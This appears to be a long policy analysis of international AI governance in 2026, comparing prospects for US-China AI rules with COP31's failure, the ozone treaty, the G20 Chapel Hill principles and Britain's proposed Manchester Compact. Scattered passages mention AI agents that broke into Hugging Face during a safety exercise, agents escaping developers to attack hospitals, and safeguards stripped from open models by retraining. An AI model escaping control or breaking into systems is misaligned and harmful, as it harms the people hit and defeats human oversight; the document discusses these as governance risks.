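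| Governments knew which tools to use | Partly: they can lend to banks, but many lack rules for releasing models | Yes: rate cuts, loans and public spending |
| Helping others also helped at home | Yes for emergency loans, less clearly for sharing software flaws | Yes |
| Others could see who was acting | Hardly, because cyber defences are secret | Yes, because budgets and interest rates are public |

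A crash in AI investment would therefore be the more likely of the two to produce a response like the one in 2008. But governments would be trying to save jobs, banks and perhaps the AI industry, and they could do that without making any model safer.

A cyberattack is less like the 2008 financial crisis, mainly because warning another country about a software flaw can mean giving up a weapon, which lending dollars abroad did not. If American officials learn of a weakness in a program that Chinese banks use, telling Beijing would protect the dollar payments those banks make to American ones. But American spies might want to use the same weakness, and telling Beijing would also reveal what American AI models can find.

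A crisis that has already begun does not guarantee generosity either. In October 2026, with fuel prices soaring, the G7 agreed to release 100 million barrels of diesel and crude oil from emergency reserves, under pressure from Trump, who wanted cheaper petrol before the midterm elections. Meanwhile, poor countries were struggling with higher interest rates. The G20 had suspended the poorest countries' debt payments early in the Covid-19 pandemic, but diplomats told BolNews that there was little support for doing so again because their own governments were deep in debt.

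## What does the failure of the 2026 climate summit show?

Nearly every government has accepted for more than thirty years that greenhouse gases could change the climate dangerously. The UN climate convention of 1992 has 198 parties, and the US Senate ratified it unanimously (WTOP News, *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world*, 2026). Climate change therefore tests a common hope about AI, that governments will act on a danger once they agree it is real. COP31, the yearly UN climate summit, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026 without its main agreement. Three days earlier, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders had pledged in Shenzhen to supply more refined fuel.

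### How the Antalya Pact failed

Turkey and Australia, which ran the summit together, wanted it to end with an "Antalya Pact" made up of two cover decisions, texts that give a summit's political message alongside its technical decisions. The first draft included a call for countries to speed up the phase-out of fossil fuels and a figure of $120 billion a year by 2035 to help developing countries cope with floods, droughts and other effects of warming. The hosts later dropped both, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 ends without a deal*.

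The final draft proposed that electricity should supply 35 percent of the world's final energy use by 2035, up from about 20 percent now. It also called for a huge expansion of carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and factories. It did not contain the words "fossil fuels" and only referred to the outcome of the 2023 summit in Dubai, where governments first called for a transition away from those fuels.

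Russia had ruled out any mention of fossil fuels, and Saudi Arabia had insisted on carbon capture, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation* (2026). About 130 countries wanted stronger language on fossil fuels and less about carbon capture. When EU officials met the Saudi energy minister to seek a compromise, he reportedly told them there was no evidence that fossil fuels caused climate change. Evidently, some governments that have joined the convention don't even accept its scientific basis.

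The EU, Britain, Norway, Panama and a group of the least developed countries refused the final draft. Darragh O'Brien, the Irish minister who spoke for the EU, said they would not accept "a COP that greenwashes fossil fuel". China, India, Japan and Saudi Arabia were willing to accept it, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *China lamenta fracasso da COP31 mas afirma que transição verde é "irreversível"*. ABC Color's *China, dispuesta a apoyar el borrador de la COP31* (2026) reported that the Chinese delegate had concerns about the text but wanted to send a positive signal of unity. China had little to lose by accepting the draft, because the text did not oblige any single country to meet its energy targets.

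The parties to the convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they have decided by consensus since their first summit in 1995. A summit's president can occasionally overrule a lone objector, as Mexico's foreign minister did with Bolivia in 2010, but is unlikely to overrule Russia and Saudi Arabia, or the 27 members of the EU.

About two-thirds of the parties wanted the pact to name fossil fuels, but the hosts removed the reference because Russia preferred no pact to one that included it. The new text failed too, because the EU and its allies would rather have no pact than one without the reference. In 2025, at COP30 in Belém, Brazil, many delegations had also wanted a reference to phasing out fossil fuels, but governments adopted a decision without it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). Some negotiators in Antalya thought the hosts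 were counting on the EU to give way again. Deciding by consensus favours the states that mind least if talks fail, which for years had been the oil producers.

A vote might have produced a stronger text, but a two-thirds majority required 132 parties and the coalition had only about that many. Even with a stronger text, Russia could have kept producing as much oil as before.

The United States sent no official delegation for the second year running. A White House spokeswoman said it was focused on "common sense, not climate nonsense", according to Business Standard's *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance*. After Belém, Matt McDonald of the University of Queensland suggested that the American absence may have "emboldened" Russia and Saudi Arabia, as Mother Jones' *Can the world address climate change without the US?* (2025) reported. That is plausible,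 but Saudi Arabia had resisted such language for decades when American delegations attended, and the pact failed in Antalya with no American delegation there to block it.

Governments did agree to extend for three more years a programme that helps workers and regions through the move to clean energy, and to make climate finance a formal agenda item. But Saudi Arabia and Russia blocked a decision on the programme for cutting emissions, according to the Indian research group quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). Countries pledged about $50 million to a climate adaptation fund that is supposed to raise at least $1.2 billion between 2026 and 2029. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported that around 80 countries voluntarily signed up to the electricity target outside the negotiations.

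The failure to agree on a pact is weaker evidence of the summit's failure than it seems. Most climate summits have ended without a cover decision, and its absence attracted attention this time because the hosts had made it their main goal. Governments also failed to adopt the Copenhagen Accord in 2009, but they used many of its principles in the Paris Agreement six years later.

### What the summit said about AI

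AI was a minor topic in Antalya. It had not been part of the formal negotiations in Belém either, according to de Carvalho's *Keeping cool on a hotter planet* (2025). On 16 November, Turkey and the UN's telecommunications agency launched the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge, a voluntary promise to use cleaner power and more efficient cooling in data centres and to report more about AI's environmental effects. The pledge creates no new obligations, according to Infobae's *Los participantes en la COP31 suscriben una declaración* (2026). It covers electricity, water and materials, not cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control.

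Turkey announced 80 endorsements of the pledge, but most came from companies and other organisations. Discover Magazine's *A Global Pledge to Combat the Environmental Impact of AI* (2026) counted only 11 governments: Algeria, Andorra, Brazil, Colombia, Germany, Luxembourg, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Korea, Turkey and Uganda. Neither the United States nor China signed. Alibaba, a Chinese company, was the only large technology firm to sign.

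The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double today's use. Coal generates about 30 percent of data centres' electricity, renewables 27 percent, gas 26 percent and nuclear power 15 percent, according to UA.News' *Turkey launches AI climate initiative in Antalya*. Governments may not know how much their technology companies emit, because they report those emissions within broader categories (Martins, 2025, *At COP30 in Brazil, Tech's Role in the Climate Crisis*).

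Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher in Amsterdam, told The Straits Times that AI development should slow down if it cannot grow without more fossil fuels or more pressure on electricity grids (*AI boom could increase reliance on fossil fuels, strain grids*). But competition over AI discourages governments from slowing down. La Razón's columnist pointed out that countries with plentiful, reliable and cheap electricity will have an advantage in attracting AI investment. A government afraid of losing that investment has a reason to keep its coal plants open, so competition over AI can worsen climate change, another danger that countries share.

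### Wide agreement and rising temperatures

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. The UN Environment Programme's October 2026 report gives projections for 2100.

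| What governments do | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue their present policies | 2.8°C |
| Carry out all their latest climate pledges | 2.6°C |
| Meet their net-zero targets as well | 2.1°C |

Even if governments kept every promise, warming would exceed the limit they agreed on. The report's safest path, which still peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C of warming, requires them to cut emissions by 18 percent between 2025 and 2030. Their pledges would cut emissions by only 5 to 8 percent.

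The report also gives a good example of why Downs and colleagues distrusted high rates of compliance. The gap between what governments have pledged and what their policies will achieve seems to have narrowed. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explains that this is largely because the UN stopped counting the American pledge when the United States left the Paris Agreement.

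Most of the shortfall has causes other than American policy. Yearly emissions are now 58.4 billion tonnes. The UN estimates that the Trump administration's policy reversals will add 0.9 billion tonnes to yearly emissions in 2030 and 0.1 to 0.2°C to projected warming, according to Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026).

Climate cooperation is difficult mainly because each country pays for its own emissions cuts but shares the benefits with everyone. Suppose avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $50 and prevents $100 of damage worldwide. A country that would suffer a tenth of that damage spends $50 to save itself $10, so it has a financial reason to wait for others even if it fully believes the science.

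Agreement has still done some good. In 2015 the UN expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming even if governments carried out their pledges, compared with 2.6°C for today's pledges. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from diplomacy and how much from cheaper solar panels and batteries, which governments had subsidised partly for climate reasons. La Razón's columnist noted that many families and businesses in Pakistan bought panels because grid electricity was expensive and unreliable.

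### Why the ozone treaty worked

Governments have dealt with a global environmental danger much more successfully before. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and similar substances. The hole is slowly shrinking, and scientists expect it to return to its pre-1980 state around 2060, according to *The absence of the giant* (2025) in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review.

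The costs and benefits of the Montreal Protocol were far more favourable than those of acting on climate change. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion by 2075 and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, so it had good reason to act whatever other countries did.

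A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could regulate factories instead of changing how billions of people travelled, farmed and heated their homes. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It had fought controls for years, but it was also developing substitutes, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. The substitutes cost more, so a worldwide ban would help DuPont sell them.

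The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Members stopped buying CFCs from them and later stopped selling CFCs to them. Members also restricted trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country could end these penalties by joining. As more countries joined, those still outside lost more trade.

Poorer countries had done little to cause the damage and wanted cheap refrigerators. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to help pay for the change. They promised $160 million over three years, plus up to $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

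The first version of the treaty only required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Once substitutes looked practical, governments tightened it, and by 1992 richer countries had agreed to stop producing CFCs by 1996. Members prefer consensus, but they can use a two-thirds vote to tighten limits on substances the treaty already covers, and the result binds everyone.

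Other countries could also detect cheating. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one CFC were rising, years after production should have stopped everywhere. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. Beijing strengthened enforcement, and the emissions fell again.

### Washington and Beijing on climate, 2014 to 2026

In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak by about 2030, when it would also get around 20 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources. The announcement made the Paris Agreement of 2015 much easier to reach, because the two largest emitters could no longer use each other as an excuse for not acting. They formally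 joined the agreement together in 2016.

Both leaders had other reasons to agree. Xi was under pressure to clean up the air in Chinese cities, and Chinese companies were already among the largest makers of solar panels. China might have met much of its target anyway. But the American target required more than existing US policies would have achieved.

Then American policy began to change with each president. Trump announced in 2017 that he would leave the Paris Agreement, and the exit took effect in November 2020. Joe Biden rejoined a few months later. In August 2022 Beijing suspended climate talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, as it did with a military hotline. The shared danger of climate change did not stop an unrelated dispute from halting the talks.

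The United States and China resumed climate talks and published the Sunnylands statement in November 2023. They revived a joint working group and supported a global effort to triple renewable energy capacity by 2030. They also promised that their next targets would cover all greenhouse gases, including methane, whereas China's earlier main targets had covered only carbon dioxide. China did not promise to stop building coal plants. In the same week, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI.

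After returning to office in January 2025, Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement again, effective 27 January 2026. The country is also due to leave the 1992 climate convention on 27 February 2027, and would be the first to do so, according to OKDiario's *Trump abandona la Convención Climática*. It failed to submit its yearly emissions data in 2025, so other governments have lost an official source of information on American emissions as well as the American pledge under the Paris Agreement.

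China stayed in the Paris Agreement. In September 2025 Xi set a target covering all greenhouse gases, as China had promised at Sunnylands, though many saw the planned cut of 7 to 10 percent from peak emissions by 2035 as modest. In June 2026 China, the EU and Canada co-hosted a meeting of climate ministers in Brussels, the Thai news agency InfoQuest reported. China was therefore willing to keep part of a bargain after the United States had left, but it also earns a great deal from selling solar panels, batteries and electric cars.

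Climate cooperation ended because American voters chose a president who called climate change a hoax, not because China cheated or the science became less certain. Democratic politicians went to Antalya to promise that the United States would return, but one of them, Representative Yassamin Ansari, admitted that they had previously told partners Trump's first term was an aberration. An AI agreement would face the same problem, since Trump's view of AI's dangers changed considerably in the two months before Shenzhen.

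### Would an AI agreement be more like the one on ozone?

In some ways advanced AI looks more like CFCs than like carbon dioxide. A few companies, nearly all in the United States or China, build the most capable models, and most depend on chips from very few suppliers. The two governments could regulate these companies without changing how everyone else lives. They could also make a deal between themselves, with no equivalent of Russia or Saudi Arabia to block it.

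A country that continued to develop AI after its rivals stopped could gain military and economic power over them, whereas one that continued to make CFCs could gain only some extra sales. Coal and oil also bring economic advantages, but burning more of them doesn't enable a country to disable a rival's power grid, as developing AI could.

A good substitute could change this. For AI, that would be a way to build equally capable but much safer systems at little extra cost. Companies would have less reason to resist a safety rule, as DuPont had less reason to resist a ban on CFCs. If the safer choice is a weaker model or a long delay, getting companies to accept it would be more like asking Saudi Arabia to leave its oil in the ground. Nobody knows yet which is more realistic, and the answer may differ between dangers. A company might spend little to stop its model from helping with biological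 weapons but a lot to make sure that a very capable agent will always accept human control.

US controls on advanced chips are already a trade penalty at least as strong as those in the Montreal Protocol. But China cannot end the controls by making its AI safer, whereas any country could escape the protocol's penalties by joining it. Offering China more chips in return for verified safety measures would be closer to the protocol's mix of penalties and rewards. Many Americans would oppose such an offer because the same chips could help China catch up.

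Cheating on an AI agreement would also be harder to detect. Scientists in South Korea could detect a banned gas from Chinese factories by sampling the air. Satellites can spot a large data centre, and its electricity use gives a rough idea of how much computing it does, but the same chips can train a dangerous new model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need records from inside the building to tell which. AI negotiators also have no equivalent of the agreed temperature limit that climate negotiators use to measure progress, and in the experiments an unknown threshold was enough to stop students from cooperating.

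An agreement with only two main parties might be easier to reach but also easier to destroy. André Corrêa do Lago, who presided over COP30, pointed out in Antalya that no other country had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement, according to Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026). The remaining members still had one another as partners, and many had their own reasons to use cleaner energy. If the United States or China left a two-country agreement to restrain AI, the other would be holding back alone. China can make money from clean energy whatever the United States does, but it is hard to think of a similar reward for developing AI more slowly than a rival.

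## Will the rival powers accept common rules for everyone?

An escaped AI agent could disable a hospital in Canada or Kenya as easily as one in China, but neither Canada nor Kenya takes part in the talks between Washington and Beijing. Many governments therefore want rules that cover everyone, but disagree mainly about who should write them. The United States will deal with China directly but opposes new international bodies. China wants the United Nations to have the central role and also promotes its own cooperation bodies. Britain, Canada and several other countries want willing states to agree on standards, and hope both powers will adopt them.

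### Who should write the rules?

On 19 November, Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," according to The Daily Jagran (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi called for cooperation on safety. Yet the next day Trump announced joint guardrails with Xi. His two statements are consistent if he objects more to other countries writing the rules than to the rules themselves.

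Washington does join international efforts when it can choose the members. In mid-November, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Its interest in working with Beijing is less steady. About a week after the September summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump opposed it.

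American officials argue that regulation would slow a technology they expect to bring growth and military strength, and that an international body would give other governments power over American companies. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. This position invites an obvious charge of self-interest, because the leading country has the most to lose from common limits, as do its companies, which the administration listens to. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were attending a meeting of G20 technology ministers in person, and Elon Musk by video. Still, the worry about slowness is reasonable, since the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons showed how little 128 states may achieve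 when each can object.

China argues that no single country should control a technology that affects every country. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", The Daily Jagran reported. He offered to help developing countries build up their AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". Later, at the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large developing economies that includes Russia and India, he proposed a shared cloud platform and a community for open-source AI. China had already proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) interpreted the summer's meetings as evidence that the US and China were moving apart.

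These plans would also serve China's interests. Every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, where China can often count on developing countries, and hosting an organisation in Shanghai would give China influence over the agenda. A government that wants the UN at the centre also seems to have little reason to set up a separate organisation at home unless it expects the UN to be too slow or too hard to steer, which is close to Washington's own complaint.

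Open models are a more serious difficulty. When a developer publishes a model's files, anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own computers. A ministry in Nairobi could use it without paying an American company or worrying that the US government might cut off access. But a criminal gang could also download it and often remove its safeguards with some further training, and the developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded. For the most capable models, China's offer to share therefore conflicts with the wish to prevent misuse that Xi expressed in Washington.

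Middle powers, such as Britain, Canada, France and Germany, would suffer from an AI disaster but have little control over the companies that might cause one. They also fear being left without the best models. In *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, Manthorpe described a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States after the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, an Anthropic model. The Carnegie Endowment thought it unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced systems, and on what terms. So some of the support for common standards comes from fear of depending on Washington rather than fear of AI.

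In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced that Britain would work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) similarly recommended pooling resources with other countries, since Britain could not be self-sufficient. Britain has been accused of wanting to write rules for an industry it can't compete in. The National reported that it has too little computing power and too few developers to match the United States or China, and has instead tried to put itself at the centre of the debate on oversight.

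Middle powers don't all want the same thing either. According to The Daily Jagran, India favours global collaboration on safe AI but prefers flexible governance adapted to local needs over strict uniform rules.

### A panel, a dialogue and a briefing at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who are to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits every year without prescribing policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and researchers to compare their approaches. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Both bodies cover only non-military AI, so they cannot address the weapons and nuclear questions on which the powers have made their most specific promises.

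When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries, including China and Russia, voted in favour. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although the panel has no power to regulate anyone.

The panel could still help by establishing which capabilities make a model dangerous. That would reduce the kind of uncertainty that kept the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment from cooperating. But a few companies, mostly American, hold the best evidence, and a panel that Washington opposes may find it hard to get. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, warn that the new UN mechanisms could be hollow, and that rival systems of rules, one led by the G7 and one by China, could split technical standards and disrupt the AI industry's supply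 chains.

On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council on AI's dangers, the Associated Press reported. The Council is the only part of the UN that can impose legal duties on every member state, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions. It could therefore bind them only to rules they had already agreed to, and would mainly serve to extend those rules to other countries.

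### What the G20 agreed at Chapel Hill

The G20 produced the widest agreement of the year that included both Washington and Beijing. The United States hosted the group's technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Before the meeting, a White House official said Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI, while Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety, according to Stan.

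Everyone present at the G20 innovation ministerial accepted a ministerial statement and a set of guidelines, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called it a "historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). He told reporters that "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), but the ministers more carefully described themselves as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill". Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales* reported that the United States had announced it would not invite South Africa to any G20 meeting during its presidency.

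The G20 statement is mostly about growth. It uses "innovation" and related words more than 20 times and "risk" four times, twice about supply chains. "Safety" appears once, in a passage on how AI could help trading partners compare test data. Neither the statement nor the Carolina Principles mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control, all of which the Bletchley Declaration covered in 2023.

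On regulation, the ministers agreed to:

- apply the existing rules for each sector where appropriate, so that a medical regulator, for example, would deal with AI in medicine;
- make new rules only for "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address;
- consider what people lose when governments delay a useful technology;
- develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", while still allowing for international discussions.

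They also wrote that governments should consider faster approval for pilot projects in supervised environments, because these "carry lower risk". That is sensible for many technologies, but less than two months earlier, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a supervised safety exercise.

Press accounts made the agreement sound more restrictive than it is. *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, said the principles call on governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) described a preference for rules on demonstrated harms over hypothetical ones. Neither point is in the text. IANS reported that Kratsios gave commercial drones as a case that needed new rules, because aviation law was not designed for large-scale drone delivery. A government could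 make the same argument about an AI agent that escapes from its developer. The principles are not binding, and they discourage new AI rules without ruling them out.

### Did China really agree?

China's assent deserves some weight because Beijing does refuse G20 texts it dislikes. It had stayed out of the finance ministers' conclusions in Asheville that same week. Lutnick admitted that governments sometimes stay outside a consensus "to make a point", but China chose not to at Chapel Hill.

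But the statement required very little of China. Its language on national sovereignty protects Beijing's strict controls on what the public may see from AI models as well as it protects American companies from foreign regulators. The European Union could accept the principles too, although its AI Act is already in force and much closer to what Washington opposed.

Some of the text also contradicts what the signatories do, though each government presumably considers its own restrictions necessary. The ministers promised to look for ways to remove "unnecessary" trade barriers, including forced technology transfers and requirements to store data locally. Washington has accused Beijing of both for years. The ministers also encouraged every member to promote access to secure and trustworthy models, less than three months after the United States suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's best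 models.

Agreeing to the statement also did not change what China wanted. Xi had promoted his own vision of international cooperation in July and was still calling for coordination on AI safety in November. In November 2025, China had also joined a G20 leaders' declaration in Johannesburg. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, the declaration tied AI to economic development and equal access, and the United States declined to join it. China thus accepted two rather different texts within ten months, a South African one about development and an American one about innovation.

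Turobov (2025) takes a more hopeful view of such texts. In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, he reports that none of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 used the language of competition, race or rivalry when discussing how to govern AI. He concludes that the G20 deliberately protected its work on AI from its members' other quarrels. But diplomats who need everyone's consent will naturally leave out the subject that divides them. The United States imposed its main chip controls on China in 2022, during the period he studied, and the ministers at Chapel Hill wrote of strengthening "national competitiveness".

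Chapel Hill is therefore good evidence that the rivals can agree on AI when the subject is growth. It is weak evidence on whether they would accept common rules about the dangers of AI, since the ministers hardly discussed those dangers in their text.

### Burnham's plan for a Manchester Compact

Britain also agreed to the Chapel Hill text, which the UK government published two days later as the *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026). On 22 September, less than three weeks after the ministers met, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI "at the heart" of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wanted a "single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it formed small working groups to draw up principles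 for each country to carry out, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reported.

Burnham gave more details to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, citing a cyberattack that had just forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. He said the attackers appeared to have used AI, though investigators had not identified them. He also said Britain's cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). His longer-term worry was that AI might begin to improve itself with little or no human involvement.

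He proposed four safeguards as the basis for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 leaders will adopt in his home region on 27 and 28 November 2027. The table compares them with the Chapel Hill text and Washington's alternative, a voluntary accord that six American companies signed with the White House in September. The last column covers the first steps the companies agreed to on 3 December, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

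| Burnham's safeguard | G20 ministers, Chapel Hill | First steps under the White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay in control and can intervene | Not mentioned | Internal controls to keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways |
| Developers disclose risks and report incidents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Independent experts assess how companies manage risks | Only a call for better ways to measure AI | An outside auditor, hired by each company by 31 December |
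| AI benefits the public | The main subject | Not mentioned |

The White House's and Burnham's policies are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Both want companies to control their models and let outsiders check the results. But the American accord involves no other government, and its auditors, whom the companies hire and pay, may be less independent than a public institute. If Washington mainly objects to foreign authority, Britain might get further by asking it to recognise equivalent checks than by asking it to join a new regime.

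### Who supports the plan, and who doubts it

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, welcomed Burnham's initiative and offered to work with Britain and its G20 partners, El Balad reported. Smout and Piper reported in *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for more international cooperation in testing new models. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, has called for international standards, The National reported. He also supported separate principles that King Charles launched with industry representatives on 4 December, which are not meant to shape regulation.

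The British government's four principles have met doubts at home. The government finished them over a weekend, according to Politico's reporting, summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek news article. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, thought they needed a great deal more work. A Labour member of parliament complained that neither the Chinese nor the US government knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Burnham told the committee that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards, but his summit takes place that month.

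*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an "honest broker". Beijing has reasons to doubt this. In September Burnham also announced an AI alliance with the United States to protect critical infrastructure, and in November Britain's cyber security agency named China as probably the country best equipped to launch an AI-powered attack on such infrastructure. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argues that Britain turned away from AI safety in 2025 to match Washington's new priorities. A state can mediate without being neutral, but it helps if both sides can predict its policy.

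Britain also plans to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order makes some sense, because companies could move work abroad to escape a strict national law. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Britain could require it to report serious incidents without waiting for an international agreement. Until Britain imposes such a rule, it is asking other countries to accept duties that it hasn't imposed at home.

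### What could standards do without the United States or China?

The British government seems to expect resistance. Enikos reported that some officials see the plan as having two stages. The first would produce technical standards that AI companies could largely enforce themselves. The second would be a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably oppose. One senior figure spoke of something like a coalition of the willing.

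Suppose Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU agree that no company may sell an advanced model to their residents until independent experts have tested it for 30 days. An American laboratory that finishes a model on 1 March might delay its launch everywhere until 31 March, because one worldwide release is simpler than two. The rule would then also protect people in the United States and China, although neither government had signed it.

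But the laboratory could also sell the model at home from 1 March and abroad from 31 March. Canadian hospitals would avoid buying a faulty product, but for 30 days criminals with American accounts could use the model to attack those hospitals. Or the laboratory might keep the model only for its own research, so a rule on sales would not apply. An agent that escaped from an internal test could still get into a Canadian hospital's network.

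Chinese open models would be even harder to control. The four governments could ban their banks and hospitals from using untested ones, but they could hardly stop individuals from downloading them.

The coalition also couldn't threaten outsiders with a loss of trade as easily as the ozone treaty's members could. Its members would want models from outside countries, and Washington has already shown it is willing to cut foreigners off. The coalition would have some power of its own, since its members buy a lot of American software and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every producer of advanced chips needs. Using that power against the United States would be risky for countries that also depend on the Americans for defence.

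Standards could be more useful as a tool for the two powers to borrow. The US-Chinese incident channel has no published definition of a serious incident. If British and Canadian experts wrote one and companies began using it in their reports, Washington and Beijing could adopt it without joining anything. Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the skill required. Reuters reported that the institute's tests of Mythos in April made other governments eager to learn from it. However, it can only test a model if the developer gives it access.

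The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) supports this modest approach. It compares the EU, which uses legal requirements to reduce bias in AI, with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which relies on voluntary standards and notices to users. The report concludes that what rules achieve matters more than their form, so different systems can work together without a single global model. This seems right for test methods and incident reports, where a Chinese regulator and an American auditor could follow the same procedure. The conclusion is less convincing for human control of AI, which the Chinese and American governments may define differently.

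Andrew Strait, who worked at the AI Security Institute until August, expected fully developed standards to take years, according to Enikos.

### The Miami summit

The result of the G20 summit is still pending, as leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at a Trump family resort in Miami, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Trump has said that Xi will attend, and Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov is to lead the Russian delegation, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

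Expectations for AI at the meeting seem low. Enikos reported that the programme was unlikely to include a separate session on technology and that the war in Ukraine would dominate. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed technical standards beforehand, and British officials intend to raise the four safeguards in private. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, expected at most a general speech from Burnham in Miami, with detailed talks to follow in 2027. If the leaders do include a passage on AI in their declaration, the Chapel Hill text is the easiest to copy, since Washington and Beijing have accepted it.
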